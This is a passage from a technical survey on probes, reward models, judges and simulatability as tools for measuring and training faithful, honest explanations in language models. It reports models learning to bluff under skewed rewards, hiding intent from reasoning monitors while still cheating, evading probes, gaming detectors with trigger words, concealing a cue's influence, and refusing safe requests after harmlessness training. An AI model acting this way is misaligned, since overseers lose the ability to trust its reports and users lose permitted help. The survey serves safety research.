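A probe works best for a property that is a momentary state of the model. If a model represents a date as doubtful while writing it, that doubt is somewhere in its activations, even if the sentence sounds confident. A developer could compare the probe's score with how confident the sentence sounds to judge whether the model is being honest.

Faithfulness also depends on what drove the answer, which is harder to read from activations. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish the concepts that a model expresses from those that it relies on. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without using it. A probe would detect gender whether or not the model used it.

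Fel and colleagues therefore measure reliance by looking at the rest of the network. If $s(z)$ is the applicant's score as a function of the activations and $v$ is the direction that represents gender, one measure is

$$\nu = \nabla s(z) \cdot v$$

This measures how fast the score changes as the activations move in the gender direction. It applies attribution to a concept inside the network instead of a word in the prompt.

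A version of this measure served as a penalty when OLMo 3 7B was trained with DPO. Ordinary DPO had made the model more likely to change its answer when a user challenged it, although a judge model found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples. Filtering the data barely helped, but the penalty kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved most of the benchmark gains. Preference pairs can therefore change a latent property even when almost none of them visibly shows it.

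Knowing that the model relied on a concept provides only half of a faithfulness label, since someone must also check whether the explanation mentions the concept. A probe can learn from examples to predict both together, as Angdembay and colleagues' probes did for hints that the model used but didn't mention. But the labels for those examples came from experiments that changed the prompt, so the probes extended the experiments and did not replace them.

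### Rewarding corrections to false claims

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which extracted about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and checked each one twice with web search. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported. The rest lacked enough information or received conflicting verdicts.

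The training procedure uses four probes:

1. **Locate.** The first probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends.
2. **Classify.** The second estimates the probability that the claim is false, and flags it if this is at least 0.7.
3. **Respond.** The *policy*, which is the model in training, sees the flagged claim in a separate context. It chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim and writes a short continuation that does so.
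4. **Score.** The third probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error without adding another. The fourth estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right part of the claim.
5. **Update.** Reinforcement learning compares 32 continuations for each flagged claim and favors those with above-average rewards.

In one example, the model wrote that the European Commission blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, then retracted this by saying it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in that year. The Commission blocked the merger in 2019, so a correction would have had to give that date.

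Retracting is much easier than correcting. Before training, Gemini graded 69% of Gemma's retractions as successful but only 15% of its corrections. If the reward for both had been the raw probability, the model would probably have learned to retract almost everything. Prasad and colleagues therefore scaled down the reward for retractions and adjusted it during training to target 60% corrections and 40% retractions. A copy of the original Gemma also checked each continuation, and vague ones received no reward.

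### Where the 58% fall comes from

Prasad and colleagues sampled 32 continuations from the trained model for each flagged claim. They kept the continuations that took the most common action, and a probe picked the best of these. With this *best-of-32* sampling, false claims fell by 58%. The table breaks down the fall, using averages over three training runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the fall |
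|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections and retractions placed in the answer | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the claims that they resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

The 10 points show that training also changed ordinary answers, even though it rewarded only the responses to flagged claims. The model still made about 63 claims per answer, so it did not achieve this by saying less. The 35 points arise mostly because the model writes more carefully after a correction appears in its answer. It also makes about 7% fewer claims, but that explains only a small part of the effect.

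Much of the reduction in false claims doesn't depend on training with the probe's reward. The original Gemma made 31% fewer false claims when it used the same detection probes and had its own corrections placed in the text. Best-of-32 sampling contributes little, since the trained model's reduction with a single continuation works out to about 57%. Supervised fine-tuning on the probes' training examples gave a 39% reduction in one run, so the reward seems to have taught the model something more.

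Training also made Gemma more likely to abandon true claims that the classifier had wrongly flagged. It kept 29% to 44% of them before training and almost none afterwards, because only corrections and retractions earned reward. The 58% figure counts each of these mistakes as a new false claim, so they do not inflate it, but a user would still see the model correct or retract claims that were true. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the text that followed.

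The probes were far cheaper than using Gemini to score every continuation. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, compared with $3,818 in computing time for the probes. The roughly 90-fold saving they report leaves out the cost of the labels. Gemini graded about 660,000 continuations to train the two reward probes, which would cost about $23,000 at the same rate. Including that cost reduces the saving to about 13-fold for a first run, though later runs could reuse the probes.

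### Why the probe reads a frozen model

During training, the policy writes the text, but a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads it and supplies the activations for the reward probes. To see why this matters, consider how training can raise the average score:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[q(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[q(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, q(z)\big]$$

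The first term makes high-scoring texts more likely. The second changes the activations so that the same text gets a higher score. With a frozen reader, $z$ doesn't depend on the policy's weights $\theta$, so the second term is zero. A bad correction therefore can't score higher just because the policy's activations have changed.

Another option is to run the probe on the policy's own activations but use its score only as a reward, with no gradient passing through it. This also removes the second term from each update, but the activations still shift as training changes the weights.

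Freezing the model provides protection, but it also limits the probe to grading the policy's text, because the frozen model's activations depend only on the prompt and that text. This limitation does little harm for false claims, since a correction is right or wrong regardless of which model wrote it.

A probe on a frozen model cannot grade faithfulness. In the earlier algebra example, the frozen model would produce the same activations for both solutions, so the probe could not tell the copied one from the one that was worked out. Such a probe is also unreliable for honesty, because the frozen model's beliefs may differ from the policy's. To reward either property, a developer has to read the policy's own activations, which training is changing.

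In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, the change was small enough for the probes to keep working. After 360 training steps, the team did best-of-32 sampling with the reward probes running on the trained model's activations. The chosen continuations resolved 55% of the correctly flagged claims, the same as when the probes ran on the original model's activations.

### Does the score measure error or belief?

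Prasad and colleagues interpret their probes' scores as the model's beliefs. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so they learned to predict which claims Gemini would reject after a web search. Those can include claims the model believes. Suppose Gemma has learned that a company was founded in 1987, when the true year is 1978. Gemma represents the claim as true, but the label marks it as false, so training pushes the probe to give it a high score.

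The probe could achieve this by recognizing the kinds of claims that Gemma often gets wrong, such as citations or details about obscure companies. Good calibration would not rule this out. If 60% of Gemma's citations were false, a probe that gave every citation a score of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated on citations without detecting Gemma's uncertainty about any particular one.

One comparison suggests that Gemma's activations contain information missing from its answers. Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from the untrained model for each flagged claim. Continuations selected with the probes resolved 34% of the correctly flagged claims, compared with 22% for those selected using Gemma's 1-to-10 ratings of its own continuations. However, the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples, while Gemma was only prompted, so the difference may come from that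 training as much as from extra information in the activations.

An experimenter could get stronger evidence by pushing the activations in the direction the probe associates with falsehood while the model considers a claim. If the direction represents belief, the model should become more likely to hedge or retract the claim, and its answers to related questions should change to match. Prasad and colleagues cite such experiments on other concepts, but the evidence they give for their own probes is accuracy, calibration and maps of the words the probes attend to.

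The choice of direction matters in such a test. Fel and colleagues tried to stop an image classifier from using the background to identify birds. Accuracy on the hardest group of images was about 90% when they used the average difference between activations for the two backgrounds as the direction, but only about 80% with a probe's weights. The best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing it, so a failed intervention along the probe's weights would not show that the model lacks the belief.

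A developer could also run two simpler checks. The first is to give Gemma a convincing but false document and see whether the probe's score follows the truth or what Gemma now appears to believe. The second is to train a probe on a different model's activations as that model reads Gemma's answers. If that probe predicted Gemma's errors as well as the original did, there would be little reason to think the original was detecting Gemma's own beliefs.

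### When a reward teaches bluffing

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides another test of what probes detect, using models that learned to give false answers. A 3-billion-parameter model was given logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from some facts and rules. The model could answer "underivable" and list everything that does follow, which earned $r$ if a checker accepted the list, or it could answer "derivable" without a valid proof, which always earned $b$. The second answer is a bluff when the goal does not follow.

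If the checker accepts a fraction $p$ of the model's lists, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, so GRPO should favor bluffing when $b$ is greater than $pr$. A model with $p = 0.77$ would therefore need $r$ to be at least 1.3 times $b$ to avoid this. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions, including code and school mathematics tasks. No run that started with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20% honest answers.

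At values slightly below 1, a model could still recover if its lists improved before it stopped attempting them. At 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs with the checker but ended at 68% to 85%. Four other runs rewarded honest answers at random with the same initial average, so better lists did not increase the reward, and all four runs collapsed.

The puzzles where "derivable" is correct complicate the rule, because they push the model toward the same word as the bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov's fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

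$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate on puzzles where the model still gives both answers, and $\kappa$ is the relative strength of this push. The push fades as the model settles on the derivable puzzles, which explains why some runs first dipped toward bluffing and then recovered. Paying too much for the honest answer also caused errors. In the code task, the model earned $r$ by showing an input on which a program fails. When $pr/b$ was 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

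A favorable reward can still be useful early in training. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model on harder puzzles with a reward given only for checked answers, then switched to a less favorable reward. The model stayed at least 67% honest, whereas the same model trained on the less favorable reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

### What the probe still read after the collapse

Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe that used the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the goal was derivable, with 99% accuracy. They never used the probe as a reward, and they applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so it usually scored underivable puzzles lower than derivable ones. But at its original cutoff, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable.

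They conclude that the models still represented the truth and were bluffing. The AUROC does show that the activations still contained information about the right answer. But the original model was about 99% honest, so "this goal is derivable" and "the model will say derivable" were nearly the same label when they fitted the probe. The probe may have learned a mixture of the two. That would explain why its scores for underivable puzzles moved toward "derivable" along with the model's answers, but didn't reach its scores for derivable ones.

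The failed cutoff would matter for preference pairs because two answers to the same puzzle share a prompt. This probe therefore gives them the same score, and the developer needs the cutoff to decide which answer is honest. With the old cutoff, the bluff would become the chosen response for most underivable puzzles. Since the scores kept their order, a small set of puzzles with known answers could be enough to set a new cutoff.

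Training a model against a probe's score can leave a behavior in place while the probe stops detecting it. Fel and colleagues tested how much this depends on how the score is used in training. In one experiment, a model solved number puzzles and lost reward when a probe detected that it was opening a forbidden file. In the other, the researchers used probes to discourage harmful answers. The table shows how well the original probes worked on the trained models.

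| Task and measure | How the score enters training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file, balanced accuracy | Gradient passes through the score | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Forbidden file, balanced accuracy | Reward only | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Harmful answers, AUROC | Gradient passes through the score | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Harmful answers, AUROC | Reward only | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 |

The original probes stayed fairly reliable when their scores were used only as rewards. In the harmful-answers task, refitting the training probe after every update did not keep the original probe reliable if the gradient still passed through the score. Fel and colleagues could confirm from the text that both behaviors had declined, but a developer who trains on a probe for belief cannot check the result this way.

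Even with a frozen reader, the policy can learn to produce text that scores well for the wrong reasons. In the harmful-answers task, rewards from a frozen model cut a harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the trained models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. With longer training, their answers turned into moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which still scored as harmless. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for the largest models and longest training runs.

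New probes fitted to the trained models recovered most of the lost accuracy in both tasks. Bottman and Oblomkov cite Nabi, who similarly found that GRPO preserved the accuracy of a refitted probe while rotating its direction. They also cite Taufeeque and colleagues, whose refitted probes could still detect code that gamed its tests, although refitted probes for deception in general did much worse.

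Refitting a probe requires labels that are still correct for the trained model. Fel and colleagues could reuse their labels because a harmful answer is harmful no matter which model processes it. A faithfulness label can become outdated as the model changes, so a developer would have to repeat the original experiment before fitting a new probe.

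## Using a reward model or judge model as the grader

A reward model or judge model needs only text, while a probe needs measured labels and activations from the model being graded. Developers can therefore easily apply a reward model or judge model to any model. They use these graders for three different tasks, but the text doesn't contain enough information for all three.

| Job | Question for the grader | Can the text settle it? |
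|---|---|---|
| Rating faithfulness | Does the reasoning report what drove the answer? | No |
| Detecting mentions | Does the response say that the cue affected the answer? | Yes |
| Ranking quality | Which response is better? | Mostly, but a better response may be less faithful |

### Rating faithfulness from the text

Two models can write the same text for different reasons, so a judge can at best detect signs that tend to accompany unfaithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges do this. Two experts labeled more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, looking for eight signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. A judge that read the whole chain had F1 scores between 42 and 79 out of 100, compared with 10 to 47 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains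 that are flagged.

These scores measure agreement with the experts, who couldn't see the computation either. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the visible signs are a proxy for reasoning that nobody can observe, but they also use the experts' labels to score methods that intervene on the reasoning. One such method, inserting mistakes into the chain, scored 45 averaged over all models and datasets, compared with 62 for the judge. The mistake test may be a poor detector, but the same result would appear if the experts' labels tracked how convincing the reasoning looks.

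Judges also make mistakes about the text itself. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted errors at known positions in some chains of thought and deleted steps from others. Judges were much worse at locating an error than at detecting that there was one, and they rated reasoning with missing steps as more complete than it was.

A judge's assessment of faithfulness is therefore a poor source of labels. A judge is more useful when a developer can check its output against the model's behavior, for example by having the judge predict the model's answers to other prompts.

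### Why a quality ranking favors unfaithful responses

In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested what happens when a grader ranks responses for general quality. They took multiple-choice questions where a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, had changed a reasoning model's answer. They sampled the model ten times per question to find two responses with the same final answer, one that described the cue's influence and one that did not. They had no access to the reward models that companies use, so they asked GPT-4o to rate each response from 0 to 10, with higher ratings for following the user's instructions.

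Excluding ties, the unfaithful response won 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The paper's breakdown by cue gives higher rates, from 65% to 100%, which can't average to the overall figures. The breakdown has wide margins of error, but every rate in it is above 50%.

One example shows why a grader might prefer the unfaithful response. The question asks which culture the temple-mound builders belonged to, and the professor wrongly says Hohokam. The faithful response says that Mississippian seems to fit best, but that it should respect the professor's choice, and answers Hohokam. The unfaithful response asserts that the Hohokam built the mounds. A grader who doesn't know that the professor's opinion changed both answers could reasonably judge the unfaithful response to be better, because it argues for its answer while the faithful one argues against its own. That preference still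 rewards hiding the professor's influence.

Some cues came with an instruction not to be biased by them, so a response that admitted their influence also admitted disobeying the instruction. But GPT-4o also preferred the unfaithful responses for cues without such an instruction, including the professor's opinion.

Choosing the shorter response had a similar effect, selecting the unfaithful one 69% of the time for Gemini, 73% for DeepSeek and 82% for Qwen. A developer who penalizes length to save money may therefore also train the model to leave out its admissions.

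Chua and Evans suggest that this pressure explains a difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones. The three reasoning models they tested described the professor's influence in 47% to 68% of cases, while ordinary models did so in at most 13%. DeepSeek R1's training mostly rewarded correct answers, which gives both responses the same score, whereas ordinary models usually learn from reward models that score the whole response. But the reasoning models also wrote two to five times as much text, which left more room for a mention, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about reward models.

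### Training on a reward model's rankings

Ferreira and colleagues tested the effect of reward models more directly, using two tasks in which the prompt contains a useful cue and an instruction not to use it.

- In the mathematics task, the model solves a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" that contains the solution, along with an instruction not to use the book's solutions.
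- In the pronoun task, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about, say, a client and a toolmaker. The prompt tells it not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

Each prompt has a counterfactual version without the cue. In the mathematics task, the solution to an unrelated problem replaces the leaked one, and in the pronoun task, a neutral word such as "person" replaces the profession. The difference in accuracy or in stereotyped answers between the two versions shows how much the model relies on the cue.

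With the instruction, an off-the-shelf reward model gave high scores to correct mathematics answers that did not mention the solution and lower scores to correct answers that disclosed its use. Without the instruction, it scored both highly, so the instruction led it to penalize the disclosure.

The table shows the results of best-of-16 selection for Llama 3.1 8B, with a 27-billion-parameter reward model picking the response, in percent.

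| Measure | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: accuracy with the solution | 75.2 | 93.6 |
| Mathematics: accuracy without it | 56.4 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics: responses acknowledging the solution | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers with the profession | 56.7 | 72.4 |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers without it | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| Pronouns: responses acknowledging the stereotype | 23.3 | 30.3 |

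Accuracy with the leaked solution rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, but accuracy without it rose even more, so the increase does not by itself show growing reliance on the solution. The gap between the two conditions shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0, perhaps partly because accuracy with the solution was near its ceiling. The fall in acknowledgment is also about the size of the variation between runs. Still, the mathematics results show that the selected responses benefited from the solution and almost never acknowledged it. The pronoun results are better evidence that the reward model makes the problem worse, because the gap grew from 7.6 points to 20.9 while acknowledgment rose by only 7.

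Ferreira and colleagues also used the reward model to build preference pairs, taking the highest-scoring of ten responses to each prompt as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. After training the model with DPO on these pairs, they counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer the cue favors, did not give it on the counterfactual prompt, and did not acknowledge the cue. They tested two reward models on both tasks, using either the single most probable response or the majority of 16 samples. The share of unfaithful explanations rose in six of the eight comparisons. Both exceptions were on pronouns with the smaller reward model, so the harm depends on which reward model the developer uses.

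### Telling the reward model that the model used the cue

The remedy is to give the reward model the result of the counterfactual test. If the test suggests that the cue affected the answer, a program appends a disclaimer to the response before the reward model scores it. For mathematics, the disclaimer is "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."

Variant D adds the disclaimer whenever the answers to the original and counterfactual prompts differ. Variant C adds it only when the cue favors the original answer but not the counterfactual one, so it requires knowing which answer the cue favors. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations with the larger reward model.

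| Training | Mathematics, most probable response | Mathematics, majority of 16 | Pronouns, most probable response | Pronouns, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| DPO | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| DPO with variant D | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| DPO with variant C | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

On pronouns, both variants brought the rate below that of the untrained model. On mathematics, variant D did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, and variant C did only a little better. Both variants also helped more on pronouns than on mathematics under best-of-16 selection. Variant C closed 71% of the gap between answers with and without the cue on pronouns and 41% on mathematics, while variant D closed 32% and 9%. Adding the disclaimer to every response had little effect, so its wording alone does not explain these results.

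The counterfactual test probably misses many copied solutions, because the untrained model solves 56% of the problems without the leaked solution. If it copies the solution to a problem it could also have solved, both answers are correct and the program adds no disclaimer. Variant D also adds a disclaimer when the model answers wrongly with the solution in view and differently without it, even though the wrong answer clearly didn't follow the solution. These disclaimers lower the scores of wrong answers, which makes copied answers look better by comparison.

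On pronouns, variant D narrowed the gap in stereotyped answers between the original and counterfactual prompts from 17.6 points to 9.8 for the most probable response, but mostly because stereotyped answers to the counterfactual prompts rose from 48.4% to 54.3%. Those to the original prompts fell only from 65.9% to 64.1%. The model depended less on the profession, but it was hardly less likely to choose the stereotyped pronoun. A rise in stereotyped counterfactual answers also lowers the unfaithful rate, because an explanation counts as unfaithful only if the counterfactual answer is not stereotyped.

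### Use of the cue is not the same as a faithful report

The program adds the disclaimer whether or not the response already admits to using the cue. There are four possible cases, assuming the counterfactual test is accurate and the response gives the answer the cue favors.

| Cue changed the answer | Response says so | Faithful about the cue | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Added |
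| Yes | No | No | Added |
| No | Yes | No | Not added |
| No | No | Yes | Not added |

The disclaimer depends only on whether the cue changed the answer, so a faithful response that admits copying the solution gets the same disclaimer as an unfaithful one that doesn't mention it. A reward model could in principle detect that the unfaithful response contradicts its disclaimer, but off-the-shelf reward models aren't trained to check for this. They mostly detect an admission of breaking an instruction, which they penalize. Their rankings should therefore mainly teach the model to stop using the cue.

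Acknowledgment did rise in some conditions. On pronouns, with the larger reward model and the majority of 16 samples, it rose from 7.2% after ordinary DPO to 19.0% with variant D. One possible reason is that the disclaimer removes the advantage of leaving an admission out of the explanation. If both responses already contain an admission, making one in the explanation reduces the reward very little.

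A developer who wants the model to report the cue would have to compare the explanation with the result of the counterfactual test, as Cheah and colleagues' reward does. This comparison requires a mention detector. Ferreira and colleagues used one only for evaluation, partly so that the model could not learn to exploit the detector's weaknesses during training.

### When detectors disagree about a mention

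Their detector, Llama 3.3 70B, classified each response by whether it acknowledged the cue. They checked it against 100 hand-labeled responses from the untrained model in each task. It was right 95% of the time on mathematics but only 79% on pronouns, where it mostly erred by finding acknowledgments that were not there. For example, one response justified "his" as a common default when the gender is unknown, and the detector counted this as admitting a stereotype. Such errors count unfaithful explanations as faithful, so the true rates of unfaithfulness on pronouns are probably higher than reported.

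*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the measured rate of acknowledgment can depend on the detector. It compares three detectors on 10,276 responses in which 12 open-weight models switched to the answer that a hint suggested. A detector that searches for 38 word patterns, such as "professor suggests", found acknowledgments of the hint in 74.4% of the responses. A two-stage detector, which passes the responses that match no pattern to three judge models for a vote, found them in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found them in 69.7%. The 74.4% may be wrong, because the pattern detector's rates by hint type average about 82%. The other two figures match their breakdowns by hint type. The table shows the rates for the two-stage detector and Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the five types of hint, in percent.

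| Type of hint | Two-stage detector | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Consistency with an earlier answer | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Metadata | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| Illicitly obtained information | 88.4 | 79.4 |

The acknowledgment rates quoted earlier from *Lie to Me* were measured with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. By the two-stage detector's count, models would have acknowledged opinions more often than any other cue. The models' ranking also changed with the detector. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the two-stage detector and seventh with Claude, while OLMo 3.1 32B moved from ninth to third.

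For opinions, the two-stage detector found an acknowledgment that Claude rejected in 883 cases, and the reverse happened in only two. Typically, the response notes that the professor suggested B, then says that careful analysis also leads to B. The detector's word patterns match "professor suggested" and count it as an acknowledgment. The judges in the second stage never see the response, so they can't correct this. Claude rejects the acknowledgment because the analysis seems independent of the hint.

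Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to decide between them. For training data, though, the stricter verdict is better. The experiment showed that the model switched its answer when the hint appeared, so a response that attributes the answer to its own analysis misleads the reader. Claude reached the right label for a bad reason, since it took the response's account of itself at face value. It may also be too generous with metadata hints, where it counted a vague remark about the "expected format" as a reference to the hint.

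It is better to let the experiment determine whether the cue changed the answer and use the detector only to check whether the response says so. The judge prompt that Chua and Evans used comes close to this. It requires exact quotations as evidence and rejects a response that mentions the professor but says the model would have chosen the same answer anyway. Chua and Evans found that rewording the prompt changed the rates but affected all models similarly. Young's rankings changed more, probably because the detectors measured different things.

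### Checking a detector by hand

A developer can measure a detector's errors as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a mention, including borderline cases such as a response that names the cue and then denies its influence.
2. Draw responses at random for each type of cue.
3. Have two people label them without seeing the detector's verdicts, and settle their disagreements.
4. Calculate the *sensitivity* $q_1$, the share of real mentions that the detector finds, and the *specificity* $q_0$, the share of responses without a mention that it correctly leaves unflagged.
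5. Use both to correct the measured rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard formula for the last step:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of responses that the detector flags, and $\hat{\theta}$ is the estimated share that actually mention the cue. Suppose 5% of responses mention the cue, and sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The detector will flag $0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 14\%$ of responses, nearly three times the true rate. The formula corrects this to $(0.14 + 0.9 - 1)/0.8 = 5\%$.

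When mentions are rare, the developer needs many hand labels to estimate their rate. If the developer estimates specificity from 100 responses without a mention, that estimate alone adds a margin of error of about 7 percentage points to the corrected rate, which is more than the 5% itself. With 1,000 such responses, the margin is about 2 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample first, then labeling more of whichever kind of response contributes more uncertainty, which will usually be responses without a mention when mentions are rare.

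The correction fixes the average but not the individual labels used to build preference pairs. In the example, the detector flags 140 of 1,000 responses, but only 45 of those mention the cue. If the cue changed the answer and the developer uses a flagged response as the chosen one, that response will be one that doesn't mention the cue about two-thirds of the time. Requiring two detectors to agree would raise the share of real mentions among flagged responses from 32% to 81% if the detectors' errors were independent. But two judge models may well make the same mistakes, so people should still check a sample of the flagged responses.

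The developer must also repeat the check after training. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that when judges grade answers as correct or incorrect, their error rates can differ sharply depending on which model wrote the answers. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 1.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. A sum of 1 is no better than chance. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

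The same could happen with one model before and after training. Suppose that 20% of responses acknowledge the cue both before and after, but the trained model quotes the prompt more often, which lowers the detector's specificity from 90% to 80%. If sensitivity stays at 90%, the detector flags 26% of responses before training and 34% after. Correcting both figures with the error rates from before training gives 20% and 30%, so acknowledgment appears to rise by 10 points when it has not changed.

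### Rewarding what a monitor reads

A detector is less likely to stay accurate when its verdict is part of the reward, because training then favors any text it accepts. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at OpenAI in which rewarding a model for reasoning that a monitor approved of helped at first, but with too much training the model hid its intent and kept cheating.

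Their monitor judged only the reasoning, so the model could satisfy it by not mentioning the cue. A reward that compares mentions with measured influence removes that option, because the model loses reward when it omits an influential cue. But the model can still learn to use words that trigger the detector without disclosing the cue's influence, as Cheah and colleagues' model did when it repeated "tutorially" and earned full reward.

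## Rewarding explanations that let another model predict behaviour

A developer can score an explanation by whether it lets a second model, the *simulator*, predict the first model's behaviour, instead of asking a judge whether the explanation is good. The simulator reads a prompt along with the first model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the first model would answer a changed prompt. The developer runs the first model on the changed prompt and gives the explanation credit only if the prediction was right. An explanation that makes such predictions possible has high *simulatability*.

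In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this test to explanations in ordinary prose. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation passes if the model does say so, even though it is wrong about penguins. In one real case, GPT-4 said that a BLT would be hard to find in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. But it said no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there. A grader could easily have approved the explanation, but it gave a false picture of how GPT-4 answers such questions.

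Chen and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of changed questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer. It was only about 80% on questions with two possible answers, and it did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. To check the measure, they made a model argue for the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect an explanation that doesn't match the model's own view.

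### What the simulator could predict anyway

A simulator might make the right prediction without any help from the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have simulators predict each answer twice, with and without the explanation, and calculate the *normalized simulatability gain*:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

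Here $A$ is the simulators' accuracy. If the explanations raise it from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.3 of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations that a different model wrote for the same answers helped less, even when that model was stronger.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women traded places.

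Simulators can also succeed by doing the task themselves. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, using test sets in which half of the outputs were wrong. A simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when they saw only the text and the class names, and explanations changed few of their predictions. Replacing the class names with codes stopped this shortcut, but the best-scoring explanation then revealed only which class each code stood for, not how the classifier decides.

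The simulator's ability also matters. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain odd behaviors found in real conversations, using explanations that an investigating agent had drawn from experiments on the prompt. The trained models' explanations improved the predictions of weak simulators but misled strong ones, which did better with the conversation alone. A reward from a weak simulator could therefore favor explanations that worsen a capable reader's predictions. Better writing is unlikely to help much, since *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting the evidence behind an answer into fluent prose produced only very small gains in prediction.

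### The five steps of Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use simulatability to train a model's chain of thought. Their method, CST for short, has five steps:

1. **Change the question.** For *cue-based* counterfactuals, a program adds a cue to a two-option question, and the counterfactual is the same question without the cue. For *general* counterfactuals, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking for the least instead of the most. The program keeps a related question only if the model and the simulator disagree about its answer, so the simulator can't succeed by giving its own.
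2. **Run the model.** The model reasons about both questions and answers them. It writes one chain of thought for each cued question, or 16 for each question with a general counterfactual.
3. **Score the reasoning.** The simulator reads the original question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the counterfactual. It also makes a prediction without the reasoning.
4. **Collect examples.** Reasoning that led to a correct prediction becomes a positive example. If the model wrote none, an untrained copy of it rewrites the reasoning while keeping the answer, and tries up to ten times to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. Reasoning that failed becomes a negative example.
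5. **Train.** The model trains on both kinds of example. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat with the updated model, for up to six rounds.

The two scores in step 3 are

$$F_{\text{reasoning}} = \mathbf{1}[g(x, r, y, x') = y'] \qquad F_{\text{answer}} = \mathbf{1}[g(x, y, x') = y']$$

where $g$ is the simulator, $x$, $r$ and $y$ are the original question, reasoning and answer, and $x'$ and $y'$ are the counterfactual question and the model's answer to it. Each score is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. $F_{\text{answer}}$ is the *answer-only baseline*.

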